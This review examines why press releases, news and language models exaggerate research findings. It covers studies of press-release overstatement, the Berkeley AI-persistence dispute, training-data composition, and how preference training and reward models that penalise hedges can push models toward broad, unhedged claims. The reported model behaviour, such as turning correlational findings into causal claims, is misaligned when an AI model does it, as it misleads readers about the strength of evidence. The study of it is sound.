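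Causal claims may have become more cautious even earlier. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reused their university releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015, added some from the BMJ and compared the two years. The BMJ had published the first Cardiff study between the two periods, in December 2014. Overstated causal claims fell from 28% of releases to 13%. The researchers counted only "can cause" and stronger wording, and removed references to the year so that coders would not know which year each text came from.

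Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, but the fall was not statistically significant. If press releases influence the news, overstatement should fall less in the news than in the releases, because journalists tone down some overstated releases and overstate some careful ones. Bratton and colleagues calculated that the change in releases should have reduced the news rate from about 30% to 22%.

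This design can't show that the 2014 paper caused the improvement. The researchers had no comparison group of press offices unaware of the paper, and only 98 releases qualified for the analysis. The odds ratio was 2.7, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 6.97, so the true change could have been tiny. A similar count for 2011 gave 19%, which suggests that 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. Bratton and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that staff turnover or other criticism of health news could have contributed.

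### Who writes and approves releases

Sumner and colleagues hold scientists responsible for most of the exaggeration because scientists approve university press releases. In a small survey for the 2014 study, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases were exaggerated. Sumner and colleagues think the underlying causes are competition and self-promotion among universities and time pressure on journalists.

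Press officers don't generally see themselves as exaggerating. *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* (Samuel, Williams and Gardner, 2015) is based on interviews with ten of them. All ten talked about both selling research and reporting it accurately, and they felt obliged to avoid hype, partly because it gives patients false hope. But they considered a release accurate if its facts were right, even if its style was enthusiastic. One said that "being sensationalist and accurate shouldn't be mutually exclusive". The press officers also thought it was reasonable to put the caveats at the end. One reads the end of an article first for that reason, but most readers presumably don't.

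Press offices also choose which papers to promote. *Media Coverage, Journal Press Releases and Editorials* found that leading medical journals issued press releases for 49% of observational studies but only 18% of randomised trials. The observational studies tended to be larger, so this may be a reasonable choice, but it means journalists receive more of the research that most needs a caveat about cause.

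### The Berkeley release on AI and persistence

A recent dispute shows how hard it can be to say who exaggerated. On 9 October 2026 the University of California, Berkeley, published a release headed "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". The biologist Carl Bergstrom criticised it on social media. *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* (Cutts, 2026) describes the argument that followed.

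The release was about *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked on fractions or reading questions with a chatbot that could give them the answers, while the others worked without it. The researchers then took the chatbot away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

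In all three experiments, people who had used the chatbot solved fewer of the final problems. The evidence on persistence, which the researchers measured by how often people skipped, is more mixed. Chatbot users skipped more often in the first fractions experiment (20% against 11%) and in the reading experiment (8% against 1%). The second fractions experiment was the largest and corrected a flaw in the first, which had probably removed more weak participants from the control group than from the chatbot group. In the second experiment, the skip rates did not differ significantly (10% against 7%).

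The headline goes beyond these results. "Erodes your ability" suggests lasting damage, but participants attempted the final problems immediately after losing the chatbot, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. People who skip a fraction problem that earns them nothing may also be unwilling to persist rather than unable. Bergstrom compared the design to asking people to dig holes, some with shovels and the rest with trowels, and taking the shovels away halfway through.

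Much of the wording comes from the paper, though. Its title is a generic with an unconditional causal verb, and its abstract stresses that the effects appear after about ten minutes. The introduction even suggests that AI assistance "erodes" people's capacity to persist. The headline would therefore probably not count as exaggerated under either the claim-strength scale or the overgeneralisation codes. Its main omission is the caveat about how long the effect lasts.

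Similar headlines had appeared months earlier. In May, Carnegie Mellon University, where Liu works, circulated an article by Cramer (2026), *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*. Rachit Dubey, another co-author, warned in Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* that rapid use of AI in education could produce a "generation of learners" who don't know what they are capable of. An experiment lasting about 15 minutes can't support such a broad warning.

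Dubey told Bergstrom that the press had misrepresented the study and that the authors were not to blame. Bergstrom replied that they were, because university press offices let authors check releases, while newspapers usually don't let them check articles. Cutts agrees that scientists have considerable control over releases. Bergstrom is right about the usual practice, but Dubey works at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the co-author from Berkeley is Brian Christian, so Dubey may never have had the chance to check this release.

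### How far the habit can change

The drop in exaggerated British press releases on animal research suggests that people exaggerate less when they have less reason to. According to Bratton and colleagues, universities had left animals out of releases partly to avoid drawing attention to their laboratories. The universities' pledge to be open about animal research removed that reason.

Editing also helps, but press offices don't accept every suggestion. In the 2019 trial, they accepted about 60% of the suggested changes to main claims and 59% of the suggested sentences about causation, but only 41% of the changes to headlines. They may have been more reluctant to change headlines because those have to catch a journalist's attention.

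Written guidance is cheaper. A recent example is the *Press release guide for genomic research and medicine*, which researchers in Japan developed with members of the public. An earlier Japanese guide has a 20-point checklist. But guides depend on writers noticing their own exaggeration, and the press officers Samuel and colleagues interviewed already believed they avoided hype. An editor can suggest a specific sentence even if the writer hasn't noticed the problem.

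## The view that models learned to exaggerate from human writing

Developers train language models on the kinds of press releases, news stories and abstracts in which researchers have counted exaggerations. On one view, this is enough to explain why models exaggerate, because they learned from human writing that often overstates research findings.

The argument starts from pretraining, in which the model gives some probability *p* to the word that actually comes next in a text, and the software adjusts the model to reduce the loss, −log *p*. Suppose that after "The study shows that the drug", 60% of human writers continue with "reduces" and 40% with "may". If the model gives "reduces" a probability of *q* and "may" the remaining 1 − *q*, its average loss is −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the human proportions,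 regardless of whether the drug works or what the paper claimed.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may acquire a bias towards broad claims from human writing, much as they acquire gender, racial and political biases. They point out that the models overgeneralised about as much when retested. This is weak evidence, because a bias from post-training would be just as stable.

There is some evidence that models learn other biases from their training text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4, a training corpus of 156 billion tokens (words or parts of words) taken from the web in 2019, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). They also gave a model descended from one trained on C4 thousands of questions about which of two people from different ethnic groups had done something good or bad. The model favoured "Jewish" over "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish"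 were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". This correlation covers only one pair of groups, but it is what one would expect if models copy patterns in their training text.

### News, press releases and papers in training data

Most training text now comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens by topic and format, and measured how two common quality filters change the mix. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational, while DCLM keeps pages that resemble a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

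| Share of the corpus | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| News from organisations | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Health, in any format | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Science and technology, in any format | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |

News from organisations includes company blog posts as well as press releases. Before filtering, the two kinds of news together outweigh academic writing by more than four to one. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent, so news about health and science should make up about 1.3% of the corpus. Much of that small share isn't about studies, but a model's wording about a drug trial probably depends mainly on how people write about trials, and hardly at all on the product pages and personal blogs that make up much of the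 web.

Press releases are easy to find online. *A scientometric-inspired framework to analyze EurekAlert! press releases* (2023) describes a crawl of EurekAlert! that collected 455,703 of them. *Linking Health News to Research Literature* (Wang and Yu, 2021) reports that about 40% of the site's articles are on medicine and health. The website ScienceDaily republishes releases from many sources, according to *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (2021).

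Republishing a press release may not give it much extra weight in training, because developers often delete copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes removing exact and near-exact duplicates, which cut the number of web pages from 38.7 billion to 9.8 billion. A journalist's rewrite of a release would probably survive this step.

Olmo 3's developers sorted its web pages by topic and quality but not by format, so the share of news in the training data is unknown. Web pages made up 76.1% of the final mix, and academic documents and papers another 14.5%. If the web pages had the same proportion of each format as Wettig and colleagues' unfiltered sample, both kinds of news together would be about 9% of the mix. Olmo 3 may have learned from more academic text than news, so the wording of papers may be at least as important to this view as the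 wording of headlines.

Papers also rarely appear next to their retellings in training text. The crawl of EurekAlert! found a DOI, the standard identifier for a paper, in only 21.6% of the releases, and Wang and Yu note that many news stories don't link to the research. A model can easily learn that people write "coffee prevents diabetes", but its training text rarely pairs that claim with the paper's own wording, "was associated with". It probably learns a usual style for reporting findings, and it exaggerates when that style is bolder than the source text.

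### Broad claims in papers themselves

Scientists use this bold style too. DeJesus and colleagues (2019) found at least one generic in the titles, highlights or abstracts of 89% of the psychology articles they examined. Peters and Lemeire (2023) found at least one in about 70% of 170 experimental philosophy papers. One generic was enough for a paper to count, so the share of sentences that are generics must be lower.

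Causal wording is common even in studies that only observe people. In *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, Wang and Yu (2025) used a language model to classify the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts and found a causal claim in 31.0%. They counted "can increase" as causal but "may increase" as correlational.

The 31% figure leaves out conclusions that made neither a causal nor a correlational claim. With those included, the share would be about 24% of 104,508. Wang and Yu also did not judge whether the causal claims were justified, and some observational studies use methods that can support such claims. The figure therefore shows how often a model encounters causal wording in such abstracts, not how often the abstracts exaggerate.

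Higher-ranked journals used causal wording less often. Researchers tend to test models on abstracts from leading journals, so the test abstracts are more cautious than most of those a model has learned from. Generalisation also varied by field in Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, where 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals were generalised, compared with 20 of the 100 from medical journals. A model that had learned one style for all of science would broaden many medical abstracts just by rewriting them in that style.

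### Flawed summaries in an older dataset

The clearest demonstration that models copy flaws from human summaries comes from news summarization by models that are now very old. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles. The dataset's creators removed the journalist's opening sentence from each article and used it as the summary. An opening sentence often has details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, such as a first name or a year.

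Maynez and colleagues had three annotators read summaries of 500 articles and mark anything the articles did not support. They counted a summary as having unsupported material if all three marked at least one word in common. By this standard, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries had unsupported material. The figures for four models trained on the dataset ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%.

The totals are similar, but the kinds of error differ. Annotators found material that was absent from the article in 73.1% of the journalists' summaries and 63.3% to 71.5% of the models' summaries. However, the models misrepresented something in the article in 16.9% to 19.9% of cases, compared with 7.4% for the journalists. Copying human writing explains the added material much better than it explains the misrepresentations.

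The models also copied the journalists' habit of adding details that weren't in the source, but they lacked the journalists' knowledge. A journalist who added a first name presumably knew it, while a model often made one up. One model changed the politician Zac Goldsmith's name to "Zac Goldwin". For the best of the four models, more than 90% of the summaries with unsupported material were factually wrong or unverifiable. However, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that much of the unsupported material in model summaries was true.

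Models could also learn to make broad claims from human writing. A doctor who summarises one trial as "statins reduce heart attacks" may have many other trials in mind. A model that has learned this way of writing may use it for a new drug that has been tested in only one trial.

In the XSum results, a pretrained model was more faithful than a model of the same design that started from random values, with 26.9% of its summaries fully supported compared with 20.7%. The results therefore do not show that pretraining causes the problem. Both models learned to add details by training on the BBC examples, in a later stage of training. Models could learn to exaggerate in the same way if developers used exaggerated human summaries in post-training.

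*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, still uses 1,250 XSum items to test whether a model can recognise an unfaithful summary. Some models may have been trained on the answers, though. Dodge and colleagues found 15.49% of the human summaries in XSum's test set word for word in the C4 training corpus.

### How copying can exceed the human rate

A model that learned to exaggerate by copying people can exaggerate more often than they do, because the software does not have to choose words in the proportions the model learned. If 60% of human sentences about a kind of finding are generic, a system that always picks the most likely form will write a generic sentence every time.

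The table shows how this varies with temperature, assuming that a single word determines whether a sentence is broad or restricted.

| Temperature | Broad sentences if 60% of human ones are broad | Broad sentences if 40% of human ones are broad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

If most human sentences are broad and models favor the likeliest form, models should exaggerate more at low temperatures. In the only available measurement, Peters and Chin-Yee found that broad summaries were less common at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. This is evidence against the likeliest-form argument for the models they tested. It is weaker evidence against the view that models learned to exaggerate from people, because models that copy human writing can also produce fewer broad summaries at low temperatures.

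Lowering the temperature can reduce generalisation when broad sentences are common but not in the majority. Suppose a summary has five sentences, people would make each one broad 30% of the time, and one broad sentence is enough for the summary to count as generalised. At a temperature of 1, a model that matches this rate will generalise in about 83% of summaries. At 0.7 the figure is about 73%, and near 0 it is zero.

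A model can also hedge more often than the writers it learned from if the writers who don't hedge use many different words. If 20% of people write "reduces", 20% "lowers", 20% "cuts" and 40% "may reduce", then 60% don't hedge, but "may" is still the most likely next word, so a model at a temperature near 0 would hedge every time.

A model that writes about medicine the way most people do can also exaggerate more than an unusually careful group of writers. Specialists who summarise trials for other doctors are probably such a group.

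LLaMA 3.3 70B, one of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested, does seem to have had a fixed style. When they simply asked for a summary, it generalised 71 of the 80 restricted medical abstracts (89%) and kept 18 of the 20 generalised ones general (90%), so the scope of the source text made almost no difference. Both figures are close to the 88% for abstracts in general science journals, though this may be a coincidence. ChatGPT-4o followed its source texts more closely, generalising 60% of the restricted abstracts and keeping 85% of the generalised ones general.

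Differences between models are a problem for the view that they learned to exaggerate from human writing. Developers probably train on much of the same web text, yet Claude 2 showed no overall excess of generalised summaries, while LLaMA 3.3 70B generalised nearly everything. Different filtering of that text could explain part of the gap, but so could different post-training.

Peters and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated generic conclusions as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did, and laypeople's ratings were already higher than most scientists'. They attribute such patterns to a combination of training and fine-tuning. If models simply copied human writing, their ratings would probably be closer to human ones.

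### What the view predicts

If models learn to exaggerate during pretraining, base models should already do it. A base model given an abstract followed by "In plain language, the researchers found that" should broaden the abstract's claim about as often as people do in similar texts. If base models stay close to the source text and only the assistants built from them exaggerate, pretraining is probably not the main cause.

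However, base models are no longer a pure record of human writing. The Olmo 3 developers trained their quality filter to favour pages resembling a set of examples that included chatbot conversations. They also added question-and-answer pairs and chat-style examples in a later stage of base-model training. A base model could therefore have picked up some habits from other assistants. The fairest test would use a base model saved before that later stage, ideally one trained on web pages from before chatbots became common.

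If the view is right, naming a genre in the prompt should also change how much a model exaggerates, and the genres should rank in the same order as they do in human writing. A request for a university press release should produce more causal exaggeration than a request for a journal's press release, since university releases had the higher rate in the British samples. A request for a tweet should produce broader claims than a request for a news story. Peters and Chin-Yee did not give their models a role, such as press officer or expert, but they suggest that others try it. A difference between genres would fit the view without proving it, because a model might write a punchier tweet simply to follow the instruction. Finding no difference would be harder to reconcile with the view.

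Filtering some of the news and press releases out of the training data should also lead a model to make fewer unhedged causal claims about correlational research. It may not reduce generics, because the usual filters replace some of the news with academic writing, where generics are common. FineWeb-Edu also more than doubles the share of text about health, and DCLM favours text that resembles GPT-4's conversations. Comparing models trained with and without these filters would therefore test several changes at once.

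A cleaner experiment would remove news and press releases from the training data while keeping the mix of topics the same. Wettig and colleagues have published their labelled corpus, and training one of their models, with about 1.4 billion parameters, took 183 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Models this small may write poor summaries, but researchers could compare the probabilities the models assign to "reduces" and "may reduce" after the same abstract.

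## The view that post-training makes models exaggerate more

Some of the exaggeration could also come from post-training, when developers reward the answers that raters prefer. A rater comparing two summaries of a drug trial may well choose the one that is easier to follow, sounds more certain and seems to apply to them. Phrases such as "may" and "over 26 weeks" make a summary longer and less decisive, so training on these choices would teach the model to omit such phrases.

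*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to produce text that looks like knowledge. The paper does not measure this, but there is some evidence that readers like simplified science. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) asked scientists and engineers from other fields to compare summaries of computer science papers with versions that GPT-4o-mini had simplified. The readers found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons and simpler in 70.

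Im and Färber did not ask these readers to check either version against the paper. A rater in the same position would reward the simpler summary even if it left out a limitation. But the study doesn't show that the simplified versions exaggerated, and most stayed close to the original wording.

### How preference training changes the odds

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes in two steps. First, the developer uses the raters' choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score *r*. Under the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A)), so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a score 1.5 higher for A means 82%.

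Second, the developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability of answer *y* to some prompt before this training and *p*(*y*) the probability afterwards. The training tries to maximise

Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has moved, and β, which the developer chooses, sets how much that matters. At the maximum, the derivative for each answer is zero once a constant λ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1:

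*r*(*y*) − β log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) − β − λ = 0.

Solving for *p*(*y*) shows that it is proportional to *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β). The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. For a broad and a restricted summary of the same abstract, the constants cancel:

new odds of the broad summary = old odds × exp(reward gap/β).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model writes broad summaries 35% of the time, the reward model scores them 1.5 higher than restricted ones, and β is 1. The old odds of a broad summary are 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. Multiplying them by exp(1.5), or 4.48, gives new odds of 2.41, so the model now writes broad summaries about 71% of the time.

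A gap of 1.5 means that raters prefer the broad summary 82% of the time. With a smaller β, a slight preference is enough. At a β of 0.1, the same rise to 71% needs a gap of only 0.15, which means that raters prefer the broad summary 54% of the time. The table shows the rate after training, starting from the same 35%.

| How often raters prefer the broad summary | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
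| 45% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| 50% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 55% | 40% | 59% | 80% |
| 60% | 45% | 80% | 97% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that training reaches the maximum and that all broad summaries get the same score. Neither is quite true, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

The formula also shows that this view is compatible with the view that models learned to exaggerate from human writing, because post-training multiplies odds that the model already has. The gap of 1.5 that raises 35% to 71% would raise 10% to 33% and 60% to 87%, but it would have no effect on a model that never wrote a broad summary. Models could acquire the habit in pretraining, and post-training could then strengthen it. Preference training can turn a minority wording into the usual one, whereas a low sampling temperature favours whatever wording is already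 most likely.

### Raters, reward models and hedges

The size of the effect depends on how much raters dislike hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked for this bias in four datasets of preferred and rejected answers, including one of feedback on summaries. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the preferred ones. With equal numbers of each, about 47% of the answers with hedges were preferred.

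That is a small bias. If raters prefer unhedged wording 53% of the time, the 35% in the example rises to about 38% at a β of 1, or 63% at a β of 0.1. Some of the bias may be reasonable, because writers who hedge may know less, and raters may have rejected their answers for being wrong.

Raters liked plain statements best, since emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts than in preferred ones (2.95% against 2.72%). This still matters for research summaries, because removing "may" from "may reduce" turns a hedged claim into a plain one. Readers also treat plain statements as confident ones. In a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people decided whether to rely on an AI's answers to hard questions about capital cities. They relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and chose to look up about 90%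 of the hedged ones.

The bias was much larger in a reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on these datasets. It gave plain replies an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the standard formula, the gap between plain and hedged replies means that the plain reply would be preferred more than 99% of the time. Training probably didn't magnify the raters' bias by that much, because the test replies were fragments such as "I think it's", in which the hedge is nearly the whole text. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless traced the overconfidence of chatbots at the time to this stage of training.

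Those models are now old, but newer ones are also biased against hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant one and four much stronger successors. They compared the scores for each answer with and without the opening words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", so a lower score for the hedged version could not be due to a worse answer. All five models gave wrong answers higher scores without the hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

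Fein and colleagues did not train language models with these rewards, and their test covered questions with known answers. A reward model could also penalise "I'm not entirely sure", which expresses the writer's own doubt, but accept "The drug may reduce pain", which expresses doubt about the evidence.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing for broad claims in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 questions, most of them about research on language processing, and had GPT-4o write a specific answer and a vaguer one to each. The rankings from four reward models differed from the majority human choice on more than half of the pairs, and favoured the vague answer much more often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong.

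If so, a reward model can favour broad claims more than the raters who supplied its training data do. Vagueness differs from overgeneralisation, though. In one of their examples, the specific answer is that regular exercise reduces visceral fat and lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one is that exercise "supports health". Both are generics with a causal verb, so the claim-strength scale and the overgeneralisation codes would score them the same.

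Developers can also discourage hedges without meaning to favour exaggeration. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, cuts the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond a free allowance, and by 39% for five. The penalty is meant to stop models from gaming the judge by hedging everything. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a penalty on long answers also removes hedges, although it did not test this directly. Such a penalty could also remove sample sizes and caveats, since they add length too.

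### How people and chatbots judge generics

None of these experiments used conclusions from research papers, but a survey that Peters and colleagues published in April 2026 did. It surveyed 432 people and two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Of the people, 192 were laypeople, with an undergraduate degree at most, and 240 had a higher degree, mainly in psychology or biomedicine.

Peters and colleagues chose 18 one-sentence conclusions from leading journals, half from psychology and half from biomedicine. Each had a generic version ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), a past-tense version and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Each participant saw every conclusion once, with six in each form. They rated each one on five-point scales for how widely it applied, how credible it was and its impact (how likely they were to read more about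 it, share it or use it).

The researchers ran the same survey 50 times on each chatbot through its public website, with memory switched off and a new chat for every response. The table shows by how many points each group's ratings of generics differed from laypeople's.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
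| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Both chatbots gave higher ratings than laypeople on all three scales, although Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would give the highest. The largest gap was in credibility, where ChatGPT-5 rated the generics more than a point higher than laypeople did.

Tense also affected the chatbots' ratings less than laypeople's. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, laypeople rated past-tense conclusions about a quarter of a point narrower than generics, while both chatbots rated the two forms almost the same. If a model treats "lowered" and "lowers" as equally broad, it may be less likely to keep the past tense in a summary.

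At the end of the survey, Peters and colleagues asked which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant result with a medium effect. The percentages for people are based on the 345 who made a choice, and a few of them chose more than one wording.

| Wording | People | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "XYZ is an effective treatment" | 6% | 52% | 4% |
| "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" | 64% | 48% | 56% |
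| "XYZ might be an effective treatment" | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| "XYZ was an effective treatment" | 16% | 0% | 40% |

In explaining why it chose the generic, ChatGPT-5 described it as confident, direct and easy for non-experts to use, and in one explanation it wrote that hedging "can dilute the message". Some people called the same wording overconfident. One would expect these reasons from a model trained to please raters, but a chatbot's explanation of its answer is weak evidence of how it produced that answer.

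People's choices count against the idea that raters want bold claims. Only 7% of the laypeople who made a choice picked the generic wording, barely more than the 4% of experts. They disliked "might", which some thought too vague to be informative, but by far the most popular wording was "the study suggests", which is also a hedge.

However, people may not reward the wording they recommend. Averaged over all groups, including the chatbots, hedged conclusions scored 0.14 points lower on credibility than generics, although past-tense ones scored 0.05 higher. Asking people how to report a result prompts them to think about accuracy, but a rater comparing two finished summaries may only notice that one reads better.

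### From rating a sentence to writing a summary

Rating a sentence is also a different task from summarising a paper, and neither a model's ratings nor its choice of wording seems to reliably predict what it writes. DeepSeek gave generics the highest ratings for how widely they apply, but chose the generic wording in only 2 of 50 runs. An earlier DeepSeek model had still changed "was associated" to "is associated" when it summarised the study of bariatric surgery.

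A high rating can be reasonable. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings or scientific consensus, which may be fair for a claim as well supported as the one about statins. Peters and colleagues reply that the published literature leaves out many negative results, and that specialists learn to allow for this. They also suggest that developers may train models to trust scientific sources to limit misinformation, and that this could make the models trust single findings too much. If so, post-training could encourage exaggeration even if raters didn't dislike hedges.

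The 50 runs per chatbot are repeated samples from one system, so they show how consistent that system is but provide little evidence about models in general. Both chatbots had been through pretraining and post-training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two, whereas a comparison with base models could.

There is evidence that models, as well as rating generics highly, use more of them than people do when they write. Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts*, scored essays from 0 to 1 by how many of their clauses were generic. Scores clustered around 0.5 to 0.6 for essays by American school students and by adult writers, and around 0.7 to 0.8 for essays by models on the students' topics.

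These essays had no source text, so a high score does not mean the model exaggerated. One of the models was Flan-T5, which Google trained on example answers and not on raters' preferences, so preference training is unlikely to be the only reason models write so many generics. Pretraining and the example answers used earlier in post-training may also contribute.

### When post-training rewards caution

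The formula for preference training also allows the rate to fall. If raters preferred the broad summary only 45% of the time, the rate in the table above would drop from 35% to as little as 7%. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) includes a similar case. One of its reward models learned from pairs in which the preferred answer tended to be longer and contain more hedges. After training, the correlation between the model's preferences and the number of hedges rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

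Real assistants vary too. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT and LLaMA-2 chat models used emphatic phrases more than hedges, while Claude 2 was more balanced. Claude 2 was also the model that narrowed slightly more abstracts than it broadened in the 2025 summarisation study. Its post-training may have rewarded caution, but its pretraining may also have differed.

Developers also train models without raters, on questions with checkable answers. If the only reward is for being correct, a wrong guess scores no worse than admitting uncertainty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that such training makes models' stated confidence less accurate, and that adding a reward for accurate confidence reverses the effect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports the same pattern in three small models, which were most overconfident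 after training on correctness alone and well calibrated after training with rewards based on the Brier score.

The Brier score penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right with probability *p* and its stated confidence is *c*, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.40 if its stated confidence is always 100%, and 0.24 if it is always 60%.

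This would not by itself stop a model from exaggerating research, because the score concerns the model's confidence in its own answer. A model can be quite sure, and right, that a paper found only a correlation. A faithful summary has to convey the paper's uncertainty, so a developer would need to reward the model for matching the source text.

Rewarding hedges in general would not make them match the strength of the evidence. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They estimated a model's confidence from how consistently it gave the same answer, and checked whether phrases such as "I think" went with a stable level of confidence. For GPT-5, the usual confidence behind a phrase was off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and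 0.26 on other datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. If developers rewarded more hedging, a model might write "may reduce" about a large randomised trial as readily as about a survey of coffee drinkers.

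## Whether models exaggerate more than people do

The main evidence that models exaggerate research more often than people do comes from Peters and Chin-Yee, who collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most of the models broadened claims, and the summaries contained broad claims much more often than the digests that medical experts wrote of the same articles. But the models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and experts writing for doctors are probably more careful than most people who retell research.

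### Summaries of medical abstracts

Peters and Chin-Yee started in January 2024 with four models and added six newer ones in March 2025. They used 200 abstracts, the 25 most recent at the end of 2023 from each of eight leading journals. Half came from general medical journals such as the Lancet, and half from journals that cover many sciences, such as Nature. The newer models summarised only the medical abstracts.

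Of the three prompts, the simple one contained only a request for a summary. The systematic one included an instruction to take a deep breath and work through the problem step by step, because that phrase had made answers more accurate in an earlier study. The accuracy prompt included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained at least one generalised conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts themselves contained one. A dash means the model did not receive that prompt.

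| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The newer models rarely narrowed a claim. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 abstracts and narrowed 3, and DeepSeek broadened 29 and narrowed 3.

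The excess comes almost entirely from medicine. Of the 100 general science abstracts, 88 were already generalised, which left the models only 12 restricted ones to broaden. With the simple prompt, the four older models each produced between 83 and 91 generalised summaries of these abstracts, calculated by subtracting the medical counts from the totals for all 200 abstracts.

Claude's summaries stayed closest to the abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee report no significant difference between the two for any Claude model. But their counts suggest that the newer Claude models did broaden claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened the claims of 22 abstracts and narrowed those of 2. If broadening and narrowing were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 and narrowed 3, which would occur about once in 80 times under the same assumption.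 The published regression probably did not detect this because it estimated the effects of many models, prompts and temperatures at once, so its estimate for each model had a wide margin of error.

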